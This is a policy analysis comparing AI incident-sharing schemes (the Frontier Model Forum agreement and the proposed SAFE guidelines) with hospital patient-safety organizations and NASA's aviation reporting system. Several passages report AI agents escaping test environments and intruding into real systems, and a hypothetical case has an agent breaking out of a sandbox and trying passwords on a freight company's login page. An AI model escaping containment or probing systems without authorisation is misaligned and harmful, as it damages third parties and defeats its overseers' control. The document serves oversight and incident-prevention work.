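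Sharing agreements usually reduce this risk by confining the exchange to technical subjects and restricting what recipients may do with the information. They also keep staff who set prices or release dates out of the discussion and have lawyers or a neutral body supervise it. Each firm decides alone how to act on what it learns. The Forum applies the first two limits through its three categories and nine uses. The May brief adds that the exchange brings together the teams that build technical solutions, which suggests that commercial staff stay out, though it doesn't state this as a rule. The Forum says its arrangements ensure antitrust compliance but doesn't give details.

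American officials have accepted similar arrangements in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because it is technical and very different from prices or business plans. In 2015 Congress passed an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange indicators of cyber threats and defensive measures. Much of the Forum's "threats" category resembles this kind of information, but a finding that a model can help someone build a biological weapon does not, so members have less official reassurance about sharing it.

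An exchange can also break antitrust law by excluding competitors. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative whose by-laws let member newspapers block local competitors from joining and denied its news to non-members. The Forum's agreement is far narrower, and competitors do not need its information about jailbreaks to do business. But if customers or regulators came to expect safeguards that only members knew how to build, non-members would be at a commercial disadvantage.

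In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Sharing these methods has a safety rationale, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the three companies would also profit from stopping cheaper imitations. If the sharing takes place under the March 2025 agreement, its legitimacy depends on how broadly the members interpret "safety and security", and outsiders cannot see that interpretation.

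### The first year

In February 2026 the Forum published a progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. According to the report, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance, with accompanying evaluation datasets, on how models should respond to dual-use prompts. These are requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. By May the Forum was claiming concrete safety and security improvements across its member firms.

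These claims are plausible. A company would obviously want to test its model against jailbreaks that worked on another company's, and the datasets are a concrete product. But the Forum doesn't say how many items members shared or name any flaw that a member fixed as a result. It also doesn't say whether all six firms contributed or some mostly received information, and a firm that shared nothing could still truthfully call itself a participant.

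The Forum could answer some of these questions without exposing anything dangerous by publishing the number of items in each category, the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and the number of members that changed something in response. With only six firms, even totals might reveal something, though an annual count would reveal very little.

Events in the summer of 2026 offer outsiders one rough test of the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic were both members, yet Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. Either no warning about escaping agents had been shared through the Forum by then, or one had been shared and had not prompted a search. The agreement was not the only problem, since OpenAI's own leaders had failed to recognise the early signs.

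### What SAFE would make members report

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's announcement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance began with roughly two dozen members and passed 120 within about a week. Members include chip makers and security firms, as well as banks and other companies that mainly use AI. On 4 August the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published the SAFE draft and invited public comments. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members. Hugging Face had been the victim of OpenAI's agents three weeks before the draft was published.

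Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes three kinds of event that SAFE's members would have to report:

- an AI system gains access to another organisation's system, or exploits it, without authorisation;
- an AI system breaches confidential information;
- an AI system goes on probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. The draft makes intent irrelevant, so a developer would have to report an incident even if its model mistook real systems for a simulation. The federal definition of October leaves open whether intent matters. Anthropic's intrusions from April onwards would all count under SAFE, because a model entered real systems without permission.

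The existing system for reporting software flaws doesn't handle such cases well. Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no flaw to catalogue. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an account of an agent that tested a boundary and failed to get past it.

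### The evidence and the timetable

After an incident, members would preserve a detailed record. The items in the draft, as listed in THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), include:

- the prompts, the traces of the agent's steps and its calls to software tools;
- logs, configurations, and the versions of the model and its safeguards;
- the identities and credentials the agent used, and any human approvals it received;
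- dependencies on other companies' products;
- a complete timeline.

Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that this record is like an aircraft's flight recorder. In his comparison, the recorder is the harness, the software that surrounds a model, carries out its actions and can monitor everything the model does.

Reviewers would also examine whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner had undermined a safeguard that the member relied on. This was the central issue in the cases that Anthropic disclosed in July.

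*What the evidence list actually defines*, a short commentary by TinyFish, argues that a list of required evidence also determines which events an institution can see. If a company never logs human approvals, for example, reviewers will struggle to tell whether an agent exceeded its permission or someone had approved the action. Companies with poor logs might then appear to have fewer incidents than careful ones.

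The timetable has five steps. Axios reports four of them, and Cybersecurity Dive adds the 72-hour rule.

- As soon as possible, the member tells the organisations affected.
- Within 72 hours, it tells customers about any credible exposure of their data.
- Within four business days, it sends SAFE an initial confidential report.
- Within 30 days, it publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate.
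- Within 90 days, it provides an update on its repairs.

These deadlines are demanding by 2026 standards. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, which would be hard to describe as "as soon as possible". The public report has the weakest deadline because the draft makes it "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company's lawyers could nearly always find such a constraint.

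SAFE's staff or reviewers would look for failures that recur across members and recommend ways to prevent them. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking all outgoing network traffic by default, listing the targets an agent may touch, having the isolation checked independently, monitoring actions in real time, and stopping an agent automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain. SAFE could also publish reusable tests and detection rules that other companies' software could read directly. Publication would also ease the antitrust problem, because members gain little private advantage from findings that everyone can read.

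### Neutral governance without a safe harbour

The Linux Foundation says no single vendor or industry segment would control SAFE's findings, and independent governance would represent all the groups involved. Membership would be open to model developers, companies that deploy AI, their customers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and providers of cloud and evaluation services. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control.

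On 2 September the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation's governance. This answers the suspicion that NVIDIA, which sells chips to most of the industry, would run the scheme in its own interest, but it doesn't by itself determine who would hold and read the reports. A developer might trust the Linux Foundation as a host and still object to showing its logs to a security company that could later try to sell it a solution. The developer also wouldn't want a rival on the review panel. The scheme would need rules on conflicts of interest and on how much identifying detail reviewers may see.

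A bigger obstacle is that SAFE offers no safe harbour. The draft leaves regulators and affected parties with their full legal rights, as TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* notes. A plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand as evidence the logs that a member keeps so that others can learn. The lawyer could also demand the member's account of what went wrong, which the member would have written within four business days.

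The drafters could not have solved this on their own, because a private contract can stop members from suing one another or leaking one another's reports, but it can't bind a regulator, a court or a victim who never signed it. A real safe harbour needs a law or a decision by the agency that would otherwise impose the penalty. In November, a White House panel recommended a year of liability relief for voluntary cybersecurity reports made in good faith (Linford, 2026, *Google cuts patch secrecy as AI outpaces old fix deadlines*). The recommendation protects nobody unless the government adopts it, and even then companies will need to know whether it covers an attack by the reporting company's own agents.

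The alliance is counting on companies to take part anyway, because security teams are used to exchanging information about attackers. Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy head of information security, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But a security team that shares news about an attacker is usually describing a crime against its own company or customers, whereas a developer that reports to SAFE may be describing something its own product did to a stranger, and its legal department is much less likely to approve that disclosure.

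### Where SAFE stands

SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as the current request for comments. Since then, there has been no public sign that the alliance has adopted the draft or begun accepting reports. As of December 2026, SAFE is best regarded as a detailed plan that nobody can yet judge by its results.

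Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when the draft appeared, according to SiliconANGLE, and there is no public sign that any has joined since. Two other members of the Forum have joined. Microsoft was one of the alliance's first partners, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* lists Amazon as a new member in August. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also names SpaceXAI, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which all build large models.

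The absence of those three matters a great deal because they are the most likely to have incidents to report. OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models caused the incidents that prompted the draft, and Google's Gemini reportedly broke into three companies in May. Soriano heard little pushback from the group, but these three companies had not joined it. Their reasons are not public, but may include the lack of legal protection and the alliance's campaign for open models, whose weights anyone can download. All three companies sell access to closed models.

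### One near miss in both systems

A hypothetical case shows how differently the two exchanges would work. Suppose SAFE is running by March 2027 and a developer belongs to both SAFE and the Forum. On Monday 1 March, the developer is testing an unreleased model in an environment built by an outside contractor. The environment is supposed to be sealed, but agents can fetch software packages from a download server, and one agent finds a way through that server to the internet. It finds the login page of a real freight company and tries two passwords, neither of which works. An engineer sees this within minutes and stops the test, and nobody loses any data.

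The contractor has three other customers: a rival frontier developer in the Forum, a start-up that belongs only to SAFE, and a university laboratory that belongs to neither.

Under the Forum's agreement, the developer may share the episode if it fits one of the three categories. The agent's behaviour arguably shows a capability of concern, autonomy. The published terms set no deadline, so the developer might brief the other five members that week, in May, or never. If it does, the rival can check its own test environment, since members may use shared information to find weaknesses in their own systems. The rival may not use information about the unreleased model to plan a competing product. Only members may receive the information, so the start-up, the laboratory and the freight company learn nothing through the Forum.

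SAFE's members would report only certain near misses, so suppose this one qualifies. The developer tells the freight company as soon as possible, perhaps on the same day. The 72-hour rule doesn't apply because no customer's data was exposed. By Friday 5 March, SAFE has a confidential report, and the preserved evidence includes the agent's trace and the download server's settings. Reviewers ask whether the evaluation partner undermined an assumed safeguard, which leads them to the contractor. If they count its other customers as affected parties, they can warn all three within days. The developer publishes a preliminary report by 31 March, unless it invokes one of the exceptions, and describes its repairs by 30 May.

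| Who | Through the Forum | Through SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Freight company | Nothing | The attempt on its login page, within a day or so |
| Rival developer in the Forum | The agent's behaviour and possibly the route it took, whenever the developer chooses to share | A warning within days if reviewers treat it as affected; otherwise the public report |
| Start-up in SAFE | Nothing | A warning within days if reviewers treat it as affected; otherwise a recommendation or the public report |
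| University laboratory | Nothing | A warning within days if reviewers treat it as affected; otherwise the public report |
| The public | Nothing, unless the Forum later publishes general guidance | A preliminary account by 31 March, if no exception applies |

The Forum might get a more candid account, because the developer would be sharing it with only five trusted recipients. The developer could explain how capable its unreleased model is and exactly how the agent escaped. Its lawyers would probably cut that explanation to a sentence in a report that strangers might eventually read or a court might demand.

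The example favors both exchanges because an engineer was watching. Neither exchange can share a failure that nobody has noticed, and in most of the 2026 cases the developer took weeks or months to notice the failure.

### A small trusted group or a wide one

The Forum argues in its May brief that limiting the exchange to a small set of risks lets it connect the people working on each problem, and that they will keep taking part only if the information they receive is useful. A vague mandate would flood some recipients with information they can't use, while the people who needed it might get nothing because nobody had made them responsible for receiving it.

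Some of the material is also too dangerous to circulate widely. A collection of working jailbreaks, or of prompts that draw useful answers about pathogens, helps an attacker as much as a defender. A contributor that shares a file with six recipients knows who has it and has some chance of tracing a leak, but it would have very little chance with 120.

These arguments justify keeping technical details secret when an attacker could use them, but they are much weaker for many operational lessons. A reminder to check that a contractor has really disconnected the test network, for example, is safe to share with anyone. Smaller firms may need it more than the Forum's members do, since they have fewer staff to discover it for themselves. The Forum accepts part of this criticism. It plans to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and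 to distribute safety tools more widely. It is also exploring exchanges with governments. Those plans would still leave out the organisations that an agent might break into, such as Hugging Face, which is not a member of the Forum.

SAFE would include smaller developers and potential victims, but it has drawn a similar complaint from further outside the industry. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations Development Programme official, makes it in the CircleID essay *Safe for Whom?* He once reported his own mistake to NASA's confidential system, SAFE's acknowledged model, because the report would go to a public body without commercial interests or powers of punishment. He finds no equivalent body in the SAFE draft, which is built around the participating organisations and allows governments and standards bodies only to observe.

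Accascina thinks this matters because whoever runs the exchange will define what counts as an incident. He wants public-interest institutions such as the OECD to help write the categories from the start, but without giving them access to confidential reports or a veto. He cites the internet's naming system as a warning. The United States handed coordination of that system to a private body in 1998, and in his account the arrangement did not gain international legitimacy until 2016. He also worries that by the end of a pilot phase the founding members' practices will be hard to change, and that countries far from the main AI markets will have had no part in shaping them.

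He proposes that, by default, individual reports stay confidential and the lessons become public. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe. This would tighten SAFE's 30-day rule considerably. The Forum could also adopt a version of it by publishing a general lesson from each exchange after removing details an attacker could use.

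A reader of the essay, Justin Philip Flores, raised a difficulty that wider membership wouldn't solve. Pilots report to NASA partly because they get limited immunity for it, and he doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same after the summer's incidents. Air traffic controllers can also see many mistakes without any report, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on the developers' own evidence. He asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina called it a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. A common record would help the people who read the reports, but it would give developers little reason to submit logs that embarrass them.

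## Patient safety organizations: certified intermediaries in American health care

Hospitals were similarly reluctant to report medical errors because they feared lawsuits. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, called for a national system for reporting these errors and learning from them. Congress addressed the hospitals' fear in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which gives them a federal legal privilege for the information they send to a patient safety organization (PSO), an outside body that meets criteria in the Act.

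The resulting programme is the most complete working example of voluntary reporting to qualified intermediaries, with a common format and a national network for combining records. Many hospitals say the programme has helped them, but the network has never worked as Congress intended. Most of the evidence comes from the federal health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which evaluated the programme in 2019 and 2025.

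### How an organization gets listed

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the health department, keeps the official list of PSOs. An applicant certifies that it has procedures for eight activities, such as analysing reports, spreading safety advice and keeping data confidential. It also certifies that it will meet seven criteria in the U.S. Code:

- its main activity is improving patient safety and the quality of care;
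- it has qualified staff, including licensed or certified medical professionals;
- it has genuine contracts with more than one health-care provider in every 24-month period;
- it is not a health insurer or part of one;
- it discloses its financial, reporting and contractual ties to the providers it serves, and any control they have over it;
- as far as is practical, it collects reports in a standard way that allows comparison of similar cases;
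- it uses the reports to give providers direct feedback.

Regulators, licensing bodies, accreditors and bodies that run mandatory reporting systems can't become PSOs. A PSO inside a larger organisation must keep its reports separate from the rest of that organisation and have no conflict of interest with it. When a PSO discloses ties to a provider, the department must publish a finding on whether the PSO can do its work fairly and accurately.

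The checks on PSOs are fairly light. According to an HHS guide, listing relies mainly on attestations, signed statements by the PSO that it meets the requirements. The PSO renews its certification every three years. AHRQ may inspect the PSO and can revoke its listing after giving it notice, an opportunity for a hearing and time to correct the problem.

Under the Act, if AHRQ revokes a PSO's listing, existing reports keep their protection, as do any that arrive within the next 30 days. The former PSO must return the reports to the hospitals or, with their approval, transfer them to another PSO. If returning them isn't practical, it must destroy them.

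### What becomes privileged

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of insulin because two vials look alike, and the patient recovers after treatment. The medical record shows the dose and the treatment. The hospital then interviews the staff and writes an analysis of the error for its patient safety organization.

Once the hospital has reported the analysis, it is "patient safety work product". Under the U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* (2020), a lawyer generally can't obtain it by subpoena or through discovery, and a licensing board can't demand it for a disciplinary case against the provider. It is also exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The narrow exceptions include research that the health department has approved and some criminal proceedings.

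The privilege covers the hospital's candid discussion of why the overdose happened. The medical record, billing records and other original documents are not work product, so the patient's lawyer can still learn about the overdose from them, and can question the nurse.

### From the hospital to the national network

A report can pass through five steps:

1. The hospital sends its report to the PSO.
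2. The PSO analyses it, often alongside reports from other members, and sends back advice.
3. If it chooses, the PSO forwards the report to the PSO Privacy Protection Center, which a contractor runs for AHRQ under data use agreements with the PSOs.
4. The Center removes identifying details. Neither AHRQ nor any other part of the health department has access to the identifiable version.
5. The de-identified record enters the Network of Patient Safety Databases, and AHRQ publishes statistics from it.

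The national network accepts only records in AHRQ's Common Formats, which cover unsafe conditions, near misses and events that reached a patient. PSOs may collect reports in other formats but must translate them before contributing them to the network.

The last two steps were slow to start. The Center was ready to receive data in 2012, but by 2017 it had released none to the network, because removing the identifying details had made the data less useful. AHRQ launched the network's public website in June 2019, almost 14 years after the Act.

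### What hospitals get from taking part

For *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), HHS OIG surveyed a random sample of general hospitals, of which 474 responded. It found that 59% of hospitals worked with a PSO. Of those, 97% found the relationship valuable, 80% said that a PSO's feedback had helped prevent further incidents, and 63% believed it had led to a measurable improvement in safety. The inspectors did not verify the hospitals' judgements, and hospitals that saw no benefit had probably left their PSO or never joined one.

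After one PSO warned its members about a malfunctioning medical device, a hospital found its own unit and fixed the problem. Many hospitals valued "safe tables", confidential meetings where staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong. One PSO said its membership had quadrupled since it began offering them. Providers who hesitated to submit a written report would still "talk in a protected environment".

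Among hospitals that didn't join a patient safety organization (PSO), 97% cited overlap with other safety programmes and 87% cited workload. Nearly three-quarters were unsure about the legal protection, and 61% didn't know the PSO programme well. Hospitals that report to a PSO must still file any reports the government requires, so joining meant extra paperwork. Some PSOs couldn't recruit two providers and gave up their listing.

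Patient safety organizations (PSOs) vary widely in how many hospitals they serve. AHRQ listed 108 PSOs in 2023, and 74 answered its survey. The 44 that worked with hospitals each served between 1 and 946 of them, with a median of 47.

### Why so few records reach the national network

HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) reports that only 3 of those 44 PSOs sent data to the national network in 2022. The network received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO told the inspectors that it alone collected 500,000 a year. That figure is plausible because Reed, in *Safety in 2025*, describes more than 508,000 events from members of Press Ganey's PSO in the year to November 2024.

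PSOs have little reason to contribute. They receive no federal money for their work as PSOs, and they would have to pay to convert their records. In return they would get mostly statistics about broad trends, which experts told the inspectors were often too general to help a hospital prevent anything.

The Common Formats are part of the burden. In the 2019 survey, 40 of 74 PSOs complained that the formats captured too little information, and 31 that they captured too much. A rehabilitation hospital, for example, would want to know whether a patient fell during physical therapy, which a form for general hospitals may not record. One PSO said that up to 80% of the events it received fell into the category "other". By 2023 about half of the PSOs working with hospitals used some version of the formats. But of the five PSOs the inspectors interviewed, four had modified the formats and the fifth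 didn't use them, so even those five sets of records might not have been comparable.

Hospitals also distrust the network. Some fear that the department would pass their reports to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which pays for much of their work and can penalise them. The Center exists to prevent this, but hospitals must trust it to do so. The department's plan to merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy, whose research is meant to inform the health secretary's policies, may not reassure them.

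HHS OIG suggested a federated data model to avoid both problems. Each PSO would keep its records, run the same query on them (for example, counting falls among patients who had taken a sedative), and share only the totals. The inspectors thought this could eliminate the need for the Common Formats, but that seems optimistic, because the combined total would mean little if PSOs defined a fall differently.

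AHRQ replied that it lacked the resources to link the network with other large databases in this way. According to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* page, by March 2026 AHRQ had carried out the recommendations to clarify the network's data protections and to promote patient involvement. The recommendations on new technology and on aligning the programme with other safety efforts remained open.

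### When a state requires the same record

Many states require hospitals to report certain kinds of harm. If the state in the insulin example requires a report and the hospital also sends it to its PSO, a patient's lawyer will want to know whether the report is privileged.

Courts have reached different results, partly because the cases involved different records. In 2012 an Illinois appellate court protected a pharmacy's incident reports. In 2014 the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the federal privilege does not cover reports that a hospital creates to comply with state law. The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the Kentucky and Florida decisions.

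A second Kentucky ruling, in 2016, clarified that records a hospital makes solely to report to a PSO are privileged, but that storing information in its PSO system doesn't free the hospital from other reporting duties. The health department's guidance that year also denied protection to information prepared for another purpose.

A careful hospital can therefore write a factual report for the state and a separate analysis for the PSO. In principle, this gives the state its facts and still lets the hospital discuss its mistakes in confidence, but it doubles the paperwork. It is also unclear how to treat a nurse's first written account, which the hospital may need for both documents.

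The uncertainty discourages reporting. In the 2019 survey, 57% of participating hospitals had trouble working out what counted as work product, and one PSO said some Florida hospitals were withholding reports. In 2025 hospitals told the inspectors that state officials acting for CMS had asked to see work product.

Experts at one patient advocacy organisation had the opposite worry, telling the inspectors that hospitals may be using the privilege to hide substandard care from patients and families. The Act gives patients no role in the programme, and most of the five PSOs in the 2025 interviews didn't accept reports from them. Excluding patients' reports probably loses useful information. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients and families helped to find others.

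### Most harm never became a report

An event that staff never record can't reach a PSO, however good the legal protection. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* reports that hospitals' incident systems captured only about 14% of the harm from care in a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Government reviewers identified the harm from the patients' medical records, then checked whether the hospitals' systems contained it.

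Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this underreporting, but probably not most of it. Staff did not consider 61% of the events reportable, and they did not report another 25% even though they usually reported events of that kind. A legal privilege can encourage staff who are afraid to report, but it does little when they don't think an event is reportable.

The inspectors repeated the exercise for October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals missed 49% of the events, down from 86%. Hospitals confirmed recording 35% (94 of the 266 events for which they answered the survey), and it was unclear whether they had recorded the remaining 16% or so. Even if they missed all of the unclear events, this is an improvement.

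Recording an event doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the inspectors had enough information to follow up 48 of the 94 recorded events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those and changed something after 11. The rate of harm fell only slightly, from 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in 2008 to 25% in 2018. These figures show no sign of a large national benefit from PSOs, but they don't show that PSOs failed, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without them.

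Mandatory reporting didn't solve the problem either. In 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia had mandatory reporting systems, and CMS required hospitals to report certain infections. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that the law or CMS required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events, but hospitals had reported only five. Of the eight events that state rules covered, hospitals had reported one to the states, and two of the other seven had contributed to patients' deaths. Confusion about the reporting criteria was a likely cause.

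Hospitals voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 events to outside bodies. That is a much lower share, but the count leaves out reports to PSOs because the Act protects that information. The sample is also far too small to show whether mandatory reporting works better than voluntary reporting.

### Pennsylvania's mandatory system

Pennsylvania went further than any other state with a 2002 law that requires hospitals and some other facilities to report near misses and minor events as well as serious harm. The law also created an independent state agency, the Patient Safety Authority, to learn from the reports. The governor and legislative leaders appoint its board.

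Facilities report through a single system, but the kind of event determines who receives the report. As the Patient Safety Authority (2026) explains, the law distinguishes three kinds:

- A serious event causes death or an unanticipated injury that needs further care. Reports go to the Authority and to the state health department, which regulates the facilities.
- An incident could have injured the patient but caused no unanticipated injury and needed no further care. Reports go only to the Authority.
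- An infrastructure failure, such as a major disruption of a service, could seriously compromise safety. Reports go only to the health department.

Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report near misses, but the reports go to a body whose job is to learn from them. This arrangement answers an objection to compulsory near-miss reporting, which is that nobody will admit a mistake to a regulator.

Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, count 326,672 reports in 2025, of which 96% were incidents and 4% were serious events. Some incidents were not near misses in the strict sense, because they reached the patient without doing much harm. The database has received more than 5.8 million reports since 2004.

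| | PSOs and the national network | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | Hospitals, surgical centres, birthing centres and larger abortion facilities |
| Coverage | 59% of general hospitals worked with a PSO in 2018 | All 215 hospitals, by law |
| Near misses | Accepted | Required |
| Reports in a year | 200,110 reached the network in 2022 | 326,672 in 2025 |
| Published lessons | National statistics; PSOs advise their own members | A peer-reviewed journal, a newsletter and advisers who visit facilities |

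One state thus collected more reports in 2025 than the national network had received from the whole country in 2022. The state also publishes specific lessons, which in 2025 covered patients who fall while waiting to go home, mix-ups between particular pairs of drugs, and fivefold dosing errors with a concentrated form of insulin. That year its researchers also did a first study of reported events involving AI.

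Despite the legal definition, facilities classified similar events differently for years, and in 2015 the state introduced 28 guiding principles to make reporting more consistent.

The Authority now plans to create a PSO as a separate component, because federal rules bar it from becoming one itself while it runs a mandatory reporting system. Although it already receives compulsory reports from every hospital in the state, it still sees a use for a voluntary channel with federal protection.

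### Why a count of reports doesn't measure safety

The number of reports depends on how many events occur and on what share of them staff notice and report. A hospital with 1,000 harmful events a year that recorded 14% of them would file 140 reports, while one with 500 that recorded 35% would file 175. The second hospital would look worse by its report count even though it had half as many harmful events.

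This is why safety officials often welcome a rising number of reports. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*, Pennsylvania's total grew by 9.5% in 2024, and the Authority's director called the increase gratifying because healthy reporting goes with a culture that supports safety. She may well be right, but the increase could also mean that more patients were hurt.

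Dividing the number of reports by the amount of care helps only a little. In 2025 Pennsylvania's total number of reports rose by 3.6%, while hospitals' preliminary rate fell by 0.5 to 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient days. Reports of the most harmful events fell by 5.8%, which is more encouraging because staff are less likely to overlook severe harm. Even so, Kepner and Jones warn that year-to-year changes may come from differences in reporting. Only a separate check, like the inspectors' review of medical records, can distinguish safer care from less reporting.

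### What could carry over to AI developers

AI incident reports would be much harder to de-identify, because American PSOs can draw on thousands of hospitals, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has six members. A report of a patient falling out of bed could come from any hospital, but a report of an unreleased model escaping from a cyber test could describe only a handful of companies, and people in the industry would probably guess which one. Removing the model's abilities, its tools and the network settings might hide the developer, but other engineers need those details.

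Several competing intermediaries would make little sense for so few AI developers. If three intermediaries served two developers each, none would see all three cases of a fault that had occurred once at each of three companies unless they shared their records, which most PSOs don't do. National statistics would also be of limited use, because a few unusual incidents aren't enough to show a trend.

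Companies that deploy AI are a closer match for hospitals. Many of them use the same few models, much as hospitals use the same medical devices. An intermediary that heard about similar failures from a dozen banks could warn the rest and inform the developer, as the PSO did with the faulty device. It would also find it easier to disguise the individual banks.

Safe tables would work even with only six developers, because they rely on conversation rather than a large database. The Forum's confidential exchange already resembles one but has no statutory privilege. The rules on conflicts of interest could also carry over. The ban on insurers and regulators, the disclosure of financial ties and the published finding on fairness would be useful in an industry where evaluators often depend on developers for access. No public body had to decide, for example, whether METR's free use of OpenAI's models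 affected its independence.

A similar federal privilege for AI developers would protect the analysis a developer writes for an intermediary but leave its original logs and transcripts open to courts and regulators. This would remove much of the legal risk that SAFE leaves in place. It would also raise the hospitals' dispute over whether state-required reports are privileged, because California already requires frontier developers to report some incidents. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating in the law that the privilege covers separate analyses but never reports that a state requires.

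The inspectors' review of medical records may be the most useful practice to copy. It worked because a patient's chart exists whether or not anyone noticed the harm. Transcripts of AI agents can likewise record incidents that nobody noticed at the time, and Anthropic found its own incidents by going back through them. If developers kept their transcripts, an outside reviewer could examine a random sample from each company and estimate how many incidents it had missed.

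## Aviation: confidential reports to a neutral body, and duties to report

Aviation's best-known reporting system protects the pilot, controller or mechanic who tells NASA what went wrong, whereas American health care protects the analysis that a hospital writes. The aviation system exists because one airline's warning did not reach the others. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots, but airlines then had no system for passing such details to one another's pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, and everyone on board died.

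The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but soon asked NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA had recognised that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA had the expertise to understand the reports and no power to punish the people who sent them. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

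### How NASA handles a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's guidance describe the process:

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A section called the ID strip holds the reporter's name and contact details, and the rest describes the event.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA. In both cases the names stay on.
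3. If the report reveals a pressing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can fix it.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for fuller study. They may telephone the reporter to clarify a point, then code the event in standard terms.
5. NASA returns the ID strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy.
6. After a final check, the de-identified record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

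Destroying the original report protects the reporter better than a legal privilege can, because nobody can subpoena a name that NASA no longer has. Hospitals, which rely on privilege, have spent years in court over which documents it covers. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. But destroying the report means analysts can't go back to the reporter when a similar case turns up later.

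NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. By April 2026, it said it usually received more than 10,000 a month and had received over 2.3 million since 1976, although only 8,846 came in during February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the February reports, and air traffic controllers sent 3%. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, the reporting system's director said that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that staff fully processed only about 20% of reports.

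In February 2026 NASA issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. A 2023 alert concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting to land. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed it running in different directions, and the FAA promised to correct the charts. Anthropic's cases arose from a similar mismatch, between the prompt's description of internet access and the actual network settings.

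NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, and it doesn't verify or validate the reports. *'Please do something'* (Ellis and Hicken, 2026), a CNN investigation, describes a case where both limits matter. On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada plane hit a fire truck on a runway at New York's LaGuardia Airport, killing two pilots. A controller had cleared the truck to cross. In the two years before, aviation workers had sent NASA at least a dozen reports about hazards at LaGuardia. One came from a copilot who said controllers had cleared the plane to cross a runway while another aircraft was landing. These reports don't establish what caused the crash, but they show that people had described a similar danger to the right system and that the danger persisted.

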